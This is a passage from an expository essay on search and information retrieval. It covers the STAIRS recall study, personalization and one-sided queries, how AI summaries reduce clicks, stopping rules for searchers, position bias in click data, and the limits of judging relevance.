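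It is less clear why the lawyers thought they had found so much. Sometimes a lawyer remembered more relevant documents than a search had returned. The search then continued, but the lawyer still ended it believing that it had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents. Blair found little support in the records for one possible explanation, that the lawyers mistook high precision for high recall. They sometimes asked for more searching when every document in the first set was relevant, and sometimes declared themselves satisfied after precision had dropped sharply. Precision averaged 85 percent in the searches they accepted without revision, not significantly higher than the overall average of 79 percent.

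Blair later favored an explanation from Don Swanson, who in 1960 described a "fallacy of abundance". In a large collection, almost any sensible query finds something useful. According to Swanson, finding so much "creates an illusion that little remains hidden". His explanation fits the lawyers' behavior, though the study did not test it. A test would have to vary how much the searchers found while keeping the share they missed constant.

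### How a longer query loses documents

Some single words brought up more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers joined several words, often four or five, with "and" until the set was small enough to read. Each added word can remove relevant documents along with irrelevant ones.

Blair and Maron illustrate this with a calculation for two words. The searcher thinks of the first word with probability 0.6, and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7. For the second word, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. If the four events are independent, the probability that the searcher uses both words and that a given relevant document contains both is

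$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.126$$

A query with five words has ten such probabilities. If each is 0.7, which Blair and Maron consider optimistic, their product is $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.028. If each is 0.5, the product is about 0.001, so a search would be expected to find only about one of 1,000 relevant documents.

These figures probably exaggerate the loss. The calculation counts it as a failure when the searcher doesn't think of a word, but leaving a word out of an "and" query broadens the results. If the searcher types both words, recall depends only on the probability that a relevant document contains each one, and is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. For five words at 0.7 each, it is about 17 percent. Words on the same subject also tend to occur together, which would raise recall, and a searcher who tries several queries can combine the results. But even 17 percent is very low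 for a query whose words each appear in most relevant documents.

### Who or what was at fault

One objection is that the searchers wrote poor queries, since STAIRS could in principle return almost any set of documents given the right combination of words. Blair and Maron reply that this is like a company selling you a combination lock and telling you that finding the combination is your problem. The evaluators did find better queries, but they had 40 years of experience in the field between them and sometimes spent more than 40 hours on a single request.

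Sormunen, an information scientist at the University of Tampere, makes the related criticism that tests on working systems do not separate the searcher's performance from the system's. Blair and Maron have only limited evidence on this point. When a lawyer took over the keyboard for five requests, average recall was 15.2 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for the paralegal, but with so few requests the difference could easily be chance. Separating the searcher's performance from the system's would help someone decide whether to retrain the staff or replace the software, but the lawyer who relies on the results is missing the same documents either way.

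Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on automatic search, raised a different objection in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986). He argued that the lawyers' results were typical of working systems and even represented "a high order of retrieval effectiveness". Blair and Maron had suggested that indexing by people might work better than searching the full text, but they had not tested the two side by side. Salton cited two earlier tests of human indexing. One evaluated Medlars, a medical search service whose staff assigned each article subject terms from a fixed list. The other, a NASA test, compared this kind of indexing with a search of the words in titles and abstracts.

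| Search | Documents in the collection | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAIRS | 40,000 | 20% | 79% |
| Medlars, narrow queries | 700,000 | 19% | 80% |
| Medlars, typical queries | 700,000 | 58% | 50% |
| Medlars, broad queries | 700,000 | 89% | 20% |
| NASA, words in titles and abstracts | 44,000 | 78% | 63% |
| NASA, terms assigned by experts | 44,000 | 56% | 74% |

STAIRS performed almost exactly as Medlars did with narrow queries. Medlars users who wanted more could broaden their queries and read 500 to 600 articles, of which about 135 would be relevant. In the NASA test, which used a collection about the size of the lawyers', searching the text gave higher recall than expert indexing, so Salton doubted that collection size had much effect.

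Blair replied that an evaluator who makes little effort to find missed documents will find few of them, so the system will appear to have high recall. He cites Swanson, who argued that the Medlars test used a biased method to estimate recall and that another well-known test may have overlooked about 90 percent of the relevant documents. If this is right, the recall figures in the table aren't comparable, so they cannot show that STAIRS was worse than human indexing. Blair conceded in 1996 that the study had not compared the two, but he still doubted that human indexing would have had much lower recall than STAIRS.

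Even if Salton is right that 20 percent recall was normal for a search of this kind, the lawyers were still wrong about what a normal search finds, and so was IBM. IBM told the evaluators that its own studies showed recall of 80 to 90 percent, and it used these same lawyers and paralegals to demonstrate STAIRS to potential customers.

By 1996, Blair considered the 20 percent recall a best case, because the searchers had chosen the documents themselves. A later study by Daniel Dabney found similarly poor results in databases of court decisions, where the language is more uniform, and the legal publisher Westlaw told Blair that its internal studies had similar findings. Blair expected higher recall in newspaper archives, but only in searches for a particular name or date, because reporters take care to include these.

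The searchers may have missed some documents because STAIRS held only part of the text. Editors had entered only the passages they considered most significant, a little over 100,000 of the 350,000 pages, and a query could not match words in the passages they left out. Blair and Maron do not estimate how many documents the searchers missed for this reason, so the vocabulary problem may not explain the whole gap. The study also covers only one collection and two lawyers, so its averages may not apply to other searches. But it shows that skilled people who have read the documents, care about the result and can search for as long as they want may still be badly wrong about how much they have found.

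### Search results that depend on the person

The lawyers and paralegals all searched the same collection in the same way, but on the web, the results can also depend on who is searching. In *You can't see what you can't see*, Lai and Luczak-Roesch (2019) tested how much relevant material people might miss because Google personalizes its results. Thirty public officials in New Zealand each ran two searches on their work computers, one they had done before and one that was new to them. At the same time, the researchers ran each search in two ways that hid the official's identity. One used a fresh virtual computer with no search history. The other used Startpage, a service that passes on Google results without identifying the user, through Tor, a network that hides the user's location. The officials then rated the top ten results from each search.

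With the fresh computer, 7.3 percent of the relevant results for familiar searches and 6 percent for new ones were missing from the official's own top ten. With Startpage and Tor, the figures were 16.7 and 20.3 percent. Most officials did not realize they might be missing anything, and they rarely compared Google with another search engine.

The 20.3 percent is a weak measure of personalization because Startpage and Tor also changed the service and the apparent location. The fresh computer gives a cleaner comparison. Some of the difference may be noise, since officials rated the same page differently 16 to 20 percent of the time when it appeared in two of their lists. A page in eleventh place on an official's own list would also count as missing. Hiding one's identity brought up some different relevant pages, but not more of them. For the new searches, the officials rated an average of 6.6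 of their own ten results as relevant, compared with 6.2 of the ten from Startpage.

### Requests that lean toward an answer

The words people type can also reflect what they already believe. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, report 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, crime and nuclear energy and then wrote a search term for each. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged whether each term leaned toward one answer, as "caffeine health risks" does. Depending on the topic, 9 to 34 percent did, and they tended to lean the way the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). In another study, people chose a food whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8 percent said they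 had meant to confirm a belief.

A one-sided search can change what a person concludes. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups formed different opinions. When everyone saw the same results under different search terms, the difference disappeared, so the results had caused it, not the wording. Answers from ChatGPT had a similar effect even though they acknowledged the opposing view, but that study used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. In a study of 346 students, 52 percent of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36 percent of those who had searched for its risks.

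Urminsky explained on Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* that a search engine built to maximize relevance may return the part of a debate that best confirms what the searcher already thought. Among 130 people, those who ran a second search were no less attached to their first opinion than those who ran only one. Asking people beforehand how a different search term might have changed their view helped more, cutting the gap between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

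Changing the results worked better than relying on people to change their requests. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask one of two chatbots a question about aging and mental ability. One chatbot was set to give the most relevant answer and the other to cover several perspectives, both in about 250 words. People who got the broader answer finished with more positive views of aging, but the two groups rated their answers about equally useful and relevant. Each person saw only one answer, so nobody could compare the two. Leung and Urminsky did not ask how complete people thought the answers were, but those who got the narrower answer do not seem to have found it lacking.

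### Whether matching by meaning solves the problem

Embedding search can connect "accident" with "incident", which STAIRS could not do by itself. This reduces the vocabulary problem but does not remove it. In the synonym test by Weller and colleagues, the embedding model's score fell far less than that of word matching, but it still fell by more than a third.

Names that only a few people use are harder to match than ordinary synonyms. A model trained on general text is unlikely to place "Roman circle method" near "trap correction" unless the surrounding sentences describe the same device. The owners of STAIRS had already tried to supply such links with a thesaurus, which took an engineer 18 months to build and cost about $150,000. It led to no relevant documents that ordinary searching had missed. It linked engineering terms, but the lawyers needed to know how people had talked about the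 legal issues, which was hard to predict. Even a model that matched every synonym for "accident" could miss the minutes that began "We all know why we're here", because recognizing what they were about requires knowing who met and why.

Newer methods have not always done better in legal searches. The lawyer Jason Baron came across the Blair and Maron study after a huge search of White House email, and Baron (2007) recalls that this experience led to the TREC legal track. *CIIR Experiments for TREC Legal 2007* (Turtle and Metzler, 2007) reports on six automatic ranking methods tested in the track that year. All six did much better than the typical automatic entry, but when returning the same number of documents, they had lower estimated recall than a reference query made of words joined by "and" and "or". These methods were older than today's embedding models, so the result doesn't show how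 current systems would do.

A language model can also suggest words the searcher would not have thought of. Some library search products now use one to turn an ordinary question into a query of the kind STAIRS accepted. The librarian Aaron Tay argues in *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search* that this can fix some failed searches, but that poor ranking is a bigger problem in most library systems.

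Better matching does not correct a request that leans toward one answer. A system that perfectly matches the meaning of "caffeine health risks" will return documents about the risks, including those that use other words for them. To see evidence of benefits as well, a searcher still has to think of asking for it or use a system that broadens the request.

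## When searchers stop looking and what the system then fails to learn

Even with a good request, a searcher has to decide how much of the list to read. On the web, most people open very few of the results. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) analyzed searches made in April 2022 on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. The average search listed about eight documents. People opened at least one document in 47 percent of searches, and in 13 percent they opened more than one.

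Stopping this early can make sense for the searcher. But search systems learn partly from what people open, so they learn little about documents nobody reaches.

### What people do when an AI summary comes first

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing of 900 US adults, who let researchers record the sites they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18 percent produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. The typical summary was 67 words long.

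| What the person did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In most of the remaining cases, people went to another Google page or to a site that was not in the results.

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and some people may have seen a different page in March. Google also showed summaries more often for long requests and questions, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the same data for the wording of the request and each person's habits. The differences remained, but the data can't show that the summaries caused them.

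In an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 people in the US install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group. For another, it removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. When Google produced a summary, people who saw it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summary the extension had removed. The top three results lost the most clicks. Agarwal and Sen later revised their estimate of the overall drop from 38 percent to 39.8 percent and reported that links inside the summaries drew only about 8 percent of all clicks.

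People in both groups searched equally often and rated the quality of their results similarly, so those who opened fewer sources did not seem to feel that they were missing anything. The lawyers and the New Zealand officials also had little sense of what they had missed.

Summaries don't always lead people to read less. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, report an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's website in autumn 2024. Some readers saw only a list of articles, while others also saw an AI answer that cited up to five. The answer reduced the share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary result by 21 percentage points, but 14 percent more of all searches led to a click on a cited article. Readers with AI answers opened 18 percent fewer articles per search but searched 29 percent more often, so they opened 6 percent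 more articles in total. People searching a newspaper's own site were probably more willing to read articles than most Google users.

People who want to check a Google summary also can't rely on the search results below it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026. Nearly 30 percent of the websites the summaries cited did not appear on the first page of results. A reader has to open the summary's own links to see those sources. People in the Pew data did this on about 1 percent of visits.

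### When one more document is not worth reading

A searcher who wants one good document has to weigh the chance of finding a better one against the effort of looking. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best way to do this in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Suppose that reading a document costs $c$ and reveals its value $X$, and that the searcher will use only the best document found. If the best so far is worth $r$, one more document adds $X - r$ when $X$ is larger and nothing otherwise. The searcher should keep reading until the best find reaches the value $r$ at which the expected gain from one more document equals its cost:

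$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X - r,\ 0)] = c$$

For example, suppose that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely and that reading a document costs 0.02 on the same scale. Then

$$\int_r^1 (x - r)\,dx = \frac{(1 - r)^2}{2} = 0.02, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 0.8$$

One document in five is worth at least 0.8, so the searcher reads five on average. It makes no difference whether a thousand documents remain or a billion. (On a list of only ten, the average is about 4.5, because the searcher sometimes reaches the end.)

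The document that ends the search is worth 0.9 on average. In a collection of a million documents, about 100,000 are worth more than that. But finding one of them would take ten more documents on average, so the searcher would lose 0.2 to gain only about 0.05. A person can therefore be right to stop while knowing that many better documents exist.

Weitzman's full rule also allows documents to differ in how promising they look and how long they take to read. Each document then has its own $r$. The searcher reads them in descending order of $r$ and stops when the best find is worth more than the $r$ of every unread document.

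Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organizations make decisions, argued in the 1950s that people rarely have the information for such calculations. He thought they set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it, which he called satisficing. They raise the standard if good options turn up easily and lower it if they don't. Someone who satisfices can look just like someone who follows Weitzman's rule, because both stop at the first document above some threshold. But Weitzman's threshold comes from weighing gains against costs, while Simon's comes from experience and habit.

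In the example above, settling for good enough works almost as well as the best rule, provided that the standard is reasonable:

| Standard | Documents read on average | Average value of the chosen document | Value minus the cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

Weitzman's rule assumes that one document is enough. For the lawyers who searched STAIRS, each relevant document had value of its own, so finding a good one was no reason to stop.

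The rule also assumes the searcher knows how good the documents tend to be. Someone who wrongly believes none is worth more than 0.5 would set the threshold at about 0.36, read one or two documents, and end up with about 0.65 after costs instead of 0.80. A real searcher who found a document worth 0.7 would notice the mistake, but Weitzman's rule does not account for this kind of learning.

### Learning about a list while reading it

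*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models a searcher who learns about a page of results while reading it. The system scores each document by its true relevance plus a random error, then lists the documents from highest score to lowest. The searcher sees the order but not the scores. Some pages are better throughout than others, and the searcher does not know in advance how good this one is. Reading a document reveals its relevance and gives a clue about the rest of the page.

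The searcher can stop at any point and use the best document read so far, or turn to a fallback such as asking a librarian. If $M_t$ is the relevance of the best of these options after $t$ documents, and each document costs $c$ to read, the payoff is

$$U = M_t - ct$$

Ma proves that the searcher can do no better than to read from the top down. Every document costs the same and reveals equally much about the page, but documents nearer the top are more likely to be good. The searcher then only has to decide when to stop, and should do so once

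$$M_t \ge m_t + \alpha_{t+1} + \kappa_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the searcher's current estimate of the average relevance on the page, and $\alpha_{t+1}$ is how far above or below that average the next document should be, given its position. Their sum is the relevance the searcher expects from the next document. Another look stops being worthwhile once the best option exceeds that expectation by the margin $\kappa_t$. This margin takes the place of Weitzman's threshold, and in Ma's calculations it shrinks as the searcher reads, because less remains to be learned about the page.

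In one of Ma's examples, the searcher expects an average relevance of 0, and the fallback is worth −0.5. Reading a document lowers the searcher's payoff by 0.15. The searcher expects the top document to be 0.3 better than average and the next one 0.1 better. Because the searcher is fairly unsure about the page, they shift their estimate of the average by half the difference between the top document's actual and expected relevance.

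Suppose the top document has a relevance of 1. This is 0.7 more than expected, so the searcher raises the estimate for the page to 0.35 and expects 0.45 from the next document. The best find is only 0.55 above that expectation, less than the required margin of about 0.97, so the searcher reads on. With these numbers, the searcher stops after one document only if its relevance is above about 1.83 (about a 14 percent chance) or below about −2.83 (about a 1 percent chance).

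A very bad document can end the search because it suggests that the whole page is poor, which makes the fallback more attractive. Under Weitzman's rule, however, a bad document changes neither the best find nor the threshold, so the searcher reads another.

Ma names three reasons for stopping: trust, commitment and cutting one's losses. Suppose the historian looking for a single account of the flood opens only the top article. If the archive's ranking has always been excellent, the historian may have planned to stop there whatever the article contained (trust). Or the article may be so thorough that a better one is unlikely (commitment). Or it may be about a flood on another continent, so the historian gives up on the list and asks a librarian (cutting losses). In all three cases, the record is the same, one search and one opened article.

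A later purchase or booking can help a system separate these cases, because it shows which option the person chose. Most searches for information don't end in either. Lee and colleagues note that people shown AI answers may leave without clicking because they are satisfied or because they have lost interest. The 26 percent of visits in the Pew data that ended at a page with a summary could include visits by people who got their answer, people who trusted the summary without checking it, and people who gave up.

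According to the model, mediocre documents keep people reading the longest. An excellent or terrible document ends the search, while a mediocre one leaves people unsure whether to stop. In standard models of clicking, by contrast, the better a document is, the more likely a person is to stop there. A researcher could compare the two predictions using existing records, but Ma does not test them directly.

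Ma's model simplifies real searching. Its searcher either reads a document in full or learns nothing about it, whereas people usually see a title and a short extract before they open a document. The page is also a single list, without advertisements or an AI summary. The most doubtful assumption may be that the searcher knows how accurate the ranking is. People who overestimate its accuracy, as the lawyers overestimated their searches, will trust the top result too often.

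### What clicks leave out

Google uses people's clicks to help rank pages. Pandu Nayak described several limits of this evidence to the US District Court for the District of Columbia. People can click only on the documents that Google shows them, so the earlier stages of selection have to find good documents before clicks can help. Clicks also build up over time, which favors old pages over new ones. Rare searches get few clicks, so a few careless clicks can skew the rankings.

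More clicks don't always mean a better page. Nayak testified that page quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks" at the margin. When Google slightly improves the quality of its results, tests on real users tend to look slightly worse. This is partly because people open clickbait even though the page is poor. If Google moves such a page down the list, clicks fall and the change looks like a mistake.

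Google therefore bases its main measure of quality on the ratings of about 16,000 people, who judge search results according to a 160-page guide. But they, too, rate results that the system has returned. Nayak estimated that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower this measure by about half a point out of 100, which he regarded as a significant loss. Losing a smaller but useful site might barely change the score.

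Collecting more of the same clicks is unlikely to fill the gaps in the data, because those clicks go mostly to popular documents, which already have plenty, rather than to the documents people rarely see. Around 2017, Google cut the data used by Navboost, its click-based ranking system, by about a third and found no meaningful change in the quality of its results.

AI summaries further reduce clicks, so researchers are looking for other signs of whether people found what they wanted. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a method that predicts satisfaction with a summary from how long it stayed on the screen, what the person clicked and what they searched for next. These signs can also be ambiguous. A summary may stay on the screen for a long time because it is useful or because it is confusing. Even an accurate measure of satisfaction with the summary would reveal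 little about the unopened documents below it.

### How a better ranking can leave its mistakes undiscovered

According to Ma, search systems face a "winner's curse" in which a better ranking gives people less reason to look past the top result, so the system gets less evidence of its remaining mistakes.

In Ma's basic example, a page lists ten documents whose relevance has a standard deviation of 1, and reading each one subtracts 0.1 from the searcher's net benefit. When half of the variation in the system's scores reflects real differences in relevance and the rest is error, the searcher reads 2.2 documents on average. If real differences account for 90 percent of the variation, Ma's formulas imply that every searcher reads only the top document.

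Even so, the second document is better than the first in about 18 percent of searches. The searchers are right not to read it, because doing so would gain them at most 0.04 on average and lose them 0.1. But the system never learns about these cases, because its record of how far people read would be the same if the ranking were perfect.

Ma proves that all searchers stop at the top document when the ranking is close enough to perfect. How close depends on how much effort reading takes and on the other settings. The proof does not show that every improvement in a mediocre ranking makes people read less. Real searchers differ in patience and in what they need, so some will usually look further down. They may supply much of the evidence about lower documents, though there may be few of them for a rare request.

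People can also miss the best document when the ranking is poor. Ma simulated searches with a weak ranking. The simulated searchers read 6.3 of the ten documents on average, and in 26.3 percent of searches they never reached the document with the highest expected relevance.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

People click more on documents near the top of a list, partly because they are more likely to look there. This tendency, known as position bias, makes it hard to tell from clicks alone whether the top documents are really better. A common correction starts from a simple model:

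$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{person looks at position } k) \times P(\text{document is relevant})$$

Suppose that everyone looks at the top document but only one person in ten looks at the eighth. In 1,000 searches, the top document gets 300 clicks and the eighth gets 50. Half of the about 100 people who saw the eighth document clicked on it, compared with 30 percent for the top document, so raw click counts underrate the eighth. To correct for this, the system divides each document's clicks by the chance that someone looked at it. The eighth document then counts as having 500 clicks, and the system should move it up.

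To use this method, a system needs to know how often people look at each position. It can estimate this from documents that appeared in different positions for the same request. If a document gets half as many clicks in fourth place as in second, people probably look at fourth place about half as often. Hager and colleagues tried three versions of this approach and a separate method based on similar documents. All four indicated that people on Baidu look mostly at the top.

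The correction becomes unreliable where people rarely look. If one person in a thousand sees a document, a single accidental click counts as a thousand. Hager and colleagues limited the weight of a click to ten times that of a click on the top result. This reduces the noise but still gives documents far down the list too little credit. The correction can't help a document that nobody has seen, because it has no clicks to weight.

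Ma also questions the idea that position bias is only a distortion to remove. A searcher who knows the ranking is fairly good has reason to start at the top, and where they stop gives information about the documents above that point. Reading on to a fifth document suggests that the searcher found none of the first four decisive, even if they clicked on none of them.

### Testing these methods on Baidu's records

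Baidu has released records of more than 1.2 billion searches and expert judgments for about 7,000 requests. The experts graded documents from 0 to 4. Researchers can train a ranking model on what people did and test whether its rankings match the experts' grades.

Hager and colleagues trained models on about 1.8 million of these searches, with and without corrections for position. The corrections made the models better at predicting clicks but did not consistently improve their rankings, and sometimes made them worse. For example, a language model trained to compare the documents in a list scored 8.48 against the expert grades without a correction and 7.45 with weighted clicks.

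Ma trained a model on 1.4 million searches from the same source, using how far people read instead of what they clicked. The records don't show what people read, so Ma counted how many results in a row, starting from the top, appeared on screen. The table compares the results using DCG, a score that adds up the expert grades of the top ten documents and gives more weight to those near the top.

| Ranking method | DCG for the top ten |
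|---|---|
| Random order | 6.69 |
| Model trained on clicks, with the same searches and document features as Ma's | 7.60 |
| Best click-trained model in the earlier study | 8.48 |
| Ma's model, trained on how far people read | 9.10 |
| BM25, which uses no records of behavior | 9.54 |

How far people read therefore seems to provide useful information that the click-trained models lacked. But BM25, which only matches words, still outperformed every model trained on behavior. Ma points out that the experts may want different things from the searchers, so a ranking closer to the experts' grades is not necessarily more useful to the searchers. The test can't show whether it is, because nobody recorded what the searchers thought of the documents.

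Hager and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the click-trained models' poor results. One is that the models learned only from documents that had appeared in the top ten, while the experts also graded documents from much further down the top 1,000 candidates. The models may therefore have learned to tell good results from slightly less good ones, but not to recognize bad ones. Another is that Baidu's ranking was already strong, which left little for a new model to learn from its clicks.

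A model can sometimes recognize a good document that nobody has read if it shares features with documents people have read. Ma tested this in simulated searches. When the best document had gone unread, the model trained on reading depth ranked it first 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the better of two models trained on clicks. However, the simulated searchers followed Ma's own stopping rule, which gave Ma's model an advantage. Good documents are also harder to recognize when their value depends on something the system does not record, such as whether a particular reader has already seen them.

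### Showing lower documents at random

A system can also collect the missing evidence by occasionally moving a lower document up the list at random. If people often open it and seem satisfied, the system had ranked it too low. Random moves also give a cleaner estimate of position bias, because a document's position then doesn't depend on who is searching or when. In the Baidu records, the same document may have appeared in different positions because the system used information about the person or the time of the search, which could also have affected the clicks.

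Showing a searcher a randomly chosen document usually makes that person's results worse, while any benefit goes mostly to people who search later. A company therefore has a reason to do this rarely, which makes learning slow. Suppose a system puts a random candidate from ranks 11 to 300 in fifth place in 1 percent of searches. For a request that people make 1,000 times a day, it can try ten documents a day, so each of the 290 appears about once a month. If half of the searchers look at fifth place, it would take almost five years for each document to be seen by 30 people.

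A system can speed this up by trying the more promising candidates first, but choosing them relies on the same kind of judgment that is being checked. It can also combine evidence from similar requests. For a request that only a few people make, there may be too little evidence either way, and the ranking has to depend mainly on the text. Nayak said that Google relies heavily on its language models for such requests.

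Random changes to the order also cannot help a page that the system never retrieved. When reordering does put a page where people see it, they may click on it because of an attractive title, so the system still needs a measure of the page's quality other than clicks.

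## Why nobody holds a complete judgment of which document is best

Search systems need clicks because nobody can judge every document for every request. There are too many documents, and relevance also depends on the reader and on what that reader has already read, so a judgment that is right for one person may be wrong for another. Faster judging would help with the number of documents but not with the differences between readers.

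### How many judgments it would take

About 16,000 people rated Google's results in 2023. If each judged ten pages a minute, which is fast, together they could judge 9.6 million pages an hour. Google's index holds hundreds of billions of pages, and judging 100 billion of them for a single request would take all the raters more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. They would also have to guess what a stranger needs from the search.

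People often use several documents together, and the number of possible sets grows much faster than the number of documents. The 325,000 documents in the QUEST test form about $7 \times 10^{91}$ sets of 20. Even the historian's 50 flood articles form about 10 billion sets of ten, and someone who judged one set per second would need about 325 years to judge them all.

These numbers matter only if documents affect each other's value. If each article is worth a fixed amount whatever else the historian reads, the best set of ten is the ten best articles, and the historian can find it with 50 judgments.

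### When the best document is not in the best pair

Suppose the historian has six questions about the flood: what caused it, who gave the warning, how high the water rose, which streets it reached, how many people died and who paid for the repairs. Article A covers the warning, the height, the streets and the deaths. Article B covers the cause, the warning and the height. Article C covers the streets, the deaths and the repairs.

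| Articles read | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| A | 4 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 3 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A and C | 5 |
| B and C | 6 |

If a historian with time for one article should read A, but one with time for two should read B and C, no ranking can be best for both, because the top two documents on a list always include the top one.

A system could choose A first and then the article that adds the most, and the two would answer five of the six questions. This step-by-step method works fairly well when documents may overlap but reading one never makes another more useful. Under that condition, a standard mathematical result guarantees at least 75 percent of the value of the best pair. For a set of any size, the guarantee is at least 63 percent of the value of the best set of that size. To use this method, the system must know how much each document would add.

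The guarantee fails when documents are more useful together than separately. In the STAIRS lawsuit, a report on the "Roman circle method" would have meant little to a lawyer who didn't know this was another name for the trap correction. A letter that only connected the two names would have had little value without the report. A method that picks one document at a time may therefore choose neither.

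In *Relevance* (1997), a history of the concept, Mizzaro describes researchers' different assumptions about how one document affects the relevance of another. In 1980, Brookes assumed that documents a person has already seen can only lower the usefulness of later ones. In 1988, Tiamiyu and Ajiferuke proposed a model in which one document can either substitute for another or make it more relevant.

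### How a reader's judgments change

A document on the right topic may not interest someone who already knows its contents. The philosopher and librarian Patrick Wilson made this point in 1968, and later experiments found that people's judgments change as they work. In a 1994 study that Mizzaro describes, Smithson followed 21 students preparing dissertations and measured relevance at the end of their online search, at the end of the project and by what they finally cited. Each student's results changed radically. A system trained on the students' first judgments would have learned to find documents that many of them did not end up using.

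The order in which people see documents can also affect their judgments, as Eisenberg and Barry found in the 1980s. But in a 1990 experiment, order had no such effect when people saw fewer than 15 documents, so order may matter little on a page of ten results.

People may change their judgments even when they have no project to learn from. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, reports a 1964 experiment in which 46 technical professionals judged whether 34 reports and patent documents were relevant to their interests, then did so again a month later. Those who read the full text agreed with their earlier judgments 54 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those who saw only the citations.

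The lawyers who judged the STAIRS results were much more consistent and never reversed a relevance judgment. They were judging documents for a lawsuit whose issues were fixed, while a professional's interests can easily change in a month. Relevance judgments therefore seem to be more stable when the purpose of the search is fixed.

### Wilson's and Swanson's argument

Wilson's *Two Kinds of Power* (1968), as White explains in *Patrick Wilson* (2019), distinguishes two abilities that a searcher might want. Descriptive control is the power to call up every text that fits a neutral description, such as all writings that contain the word "fatuity". Exploitative control is the power to get the texts that best serve one's purpose without having to describe them. Most searchers want exploitative control, and they need descriptive control only because, without exploitative control, they have to look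 through lists themselves.

Wilson warned that a reader might find the best text and not recognize it. He had once recommended Nehru's *Discovery of India* to anyone who meant to read only one book on India. White points out that a reader who gives up on the book has not proved the advice wrong. Someone who learns a lot from it still can't be sure the advice was right, because another book might have been even better.

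Reading the other book would not fully settle the matter either. In *Historical note*, Swanson (1988) proposed several "postulates of impotence", or limits on what information retrieval can do. According to Mizzaro, the third is that a document's relevance depends on the other documents the user has seen. Someone who has read Nehru already knows a good deal about India when they start the second book. Even with unlimited time, they could not compare the books fairly as introductions, because that would require reading each one before the other.

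The reader could ask other people which book they learned more from, and Wilson thought a well-read adviser was usually more useful than a catalog. But how useful their advice was would depend on how similar they were to the reader.

*Bibliographical control*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), argues that Wilson's distinction does not hold in practice. When staff at the medical database MEDLINE label an article as a randomized controlled trial, they are describing it. But doctors give such trials more weight than other studies, so the label also helps them find the best evidence for a treatment. Search engines likewise use descriptive features to predict what people will find useful. Wilson himself accepted that description and evaluation lie on a continuum.

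This criticism makes the searcher's position look better, because a system can use descriptions to get close to the best document without anyone judging all the others. But this does not give the searcher a way to confirm that the document is the best. ISKO also regards complete coverage of what exists, and the ability to retrieve all of it, as an unattainable ideal.

### What a searcher can still know

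Sometimes a searcher can know that nothing better exists without looking at every document. Articles B and C together answer all six of the historian's questions, so no other pair in the archive can answer more. This holds as long as the answers are correct and the historian still has only six questions. If B mentions a second flood, the historian may have a seventh question and no longer know whether B and C are the best pair.

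Wilson described another case, which he called a negative success. Suppose a bibliographer states which publications they searched and what criteria they used to choose entries. If that statement is trustworthy and the bibliography lists nothing on a subject, the reader can infer that those publications contain nothing on it that meets the criteria. Without such a statement, an empty result is inconclusive. Similarly, an empty results page from a search system is more informative if the user knows what the index contains.

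These inferences could be wrong, because a bibliographer can overlook a book. But if knowledge requires only good reasons, and not ruling out every possible error, a searcher can know that a document is good, that it is better than the others they compared it with, and sometimes that no document of a certain description exists. Wilson and Swanson's argument rules out only knowing that an open-ended search has found the best document for a reader whose needs are still changing.

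Courts do not require certainty that no documents are missing either. In a dispute over a request for government records, the Tenth Circuit (2009), a US federal appeals court, considered whether the agency had searched adequately, not "whether any further documents might conceivably exist".

### Ranking documents by their probability of relevance

Search systems usually avoid judging sets by scoring each document separately. The standard justification is the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. According to this principle, a system should list documents in order of how likely they are to be relevant, with the likeliest first. If $p_i$ is the probability that the document in position $i$ is relevant, then

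$$\mathbb{E}[\text{relevant documents in the top } k] = p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_k$$

Replacing a document whose probability is 0.4 with one whose probability is 0.6 adds 0.2 to the sum, so the sum is largest when the top $k$ are the $k$ documents with the highest probabilities. This is true for every $k$, so one list can serve people who stop at different points. The flood example had no such list because the historian was counting answered questions rather than relevant articles, and the articles answered some of the same questions.

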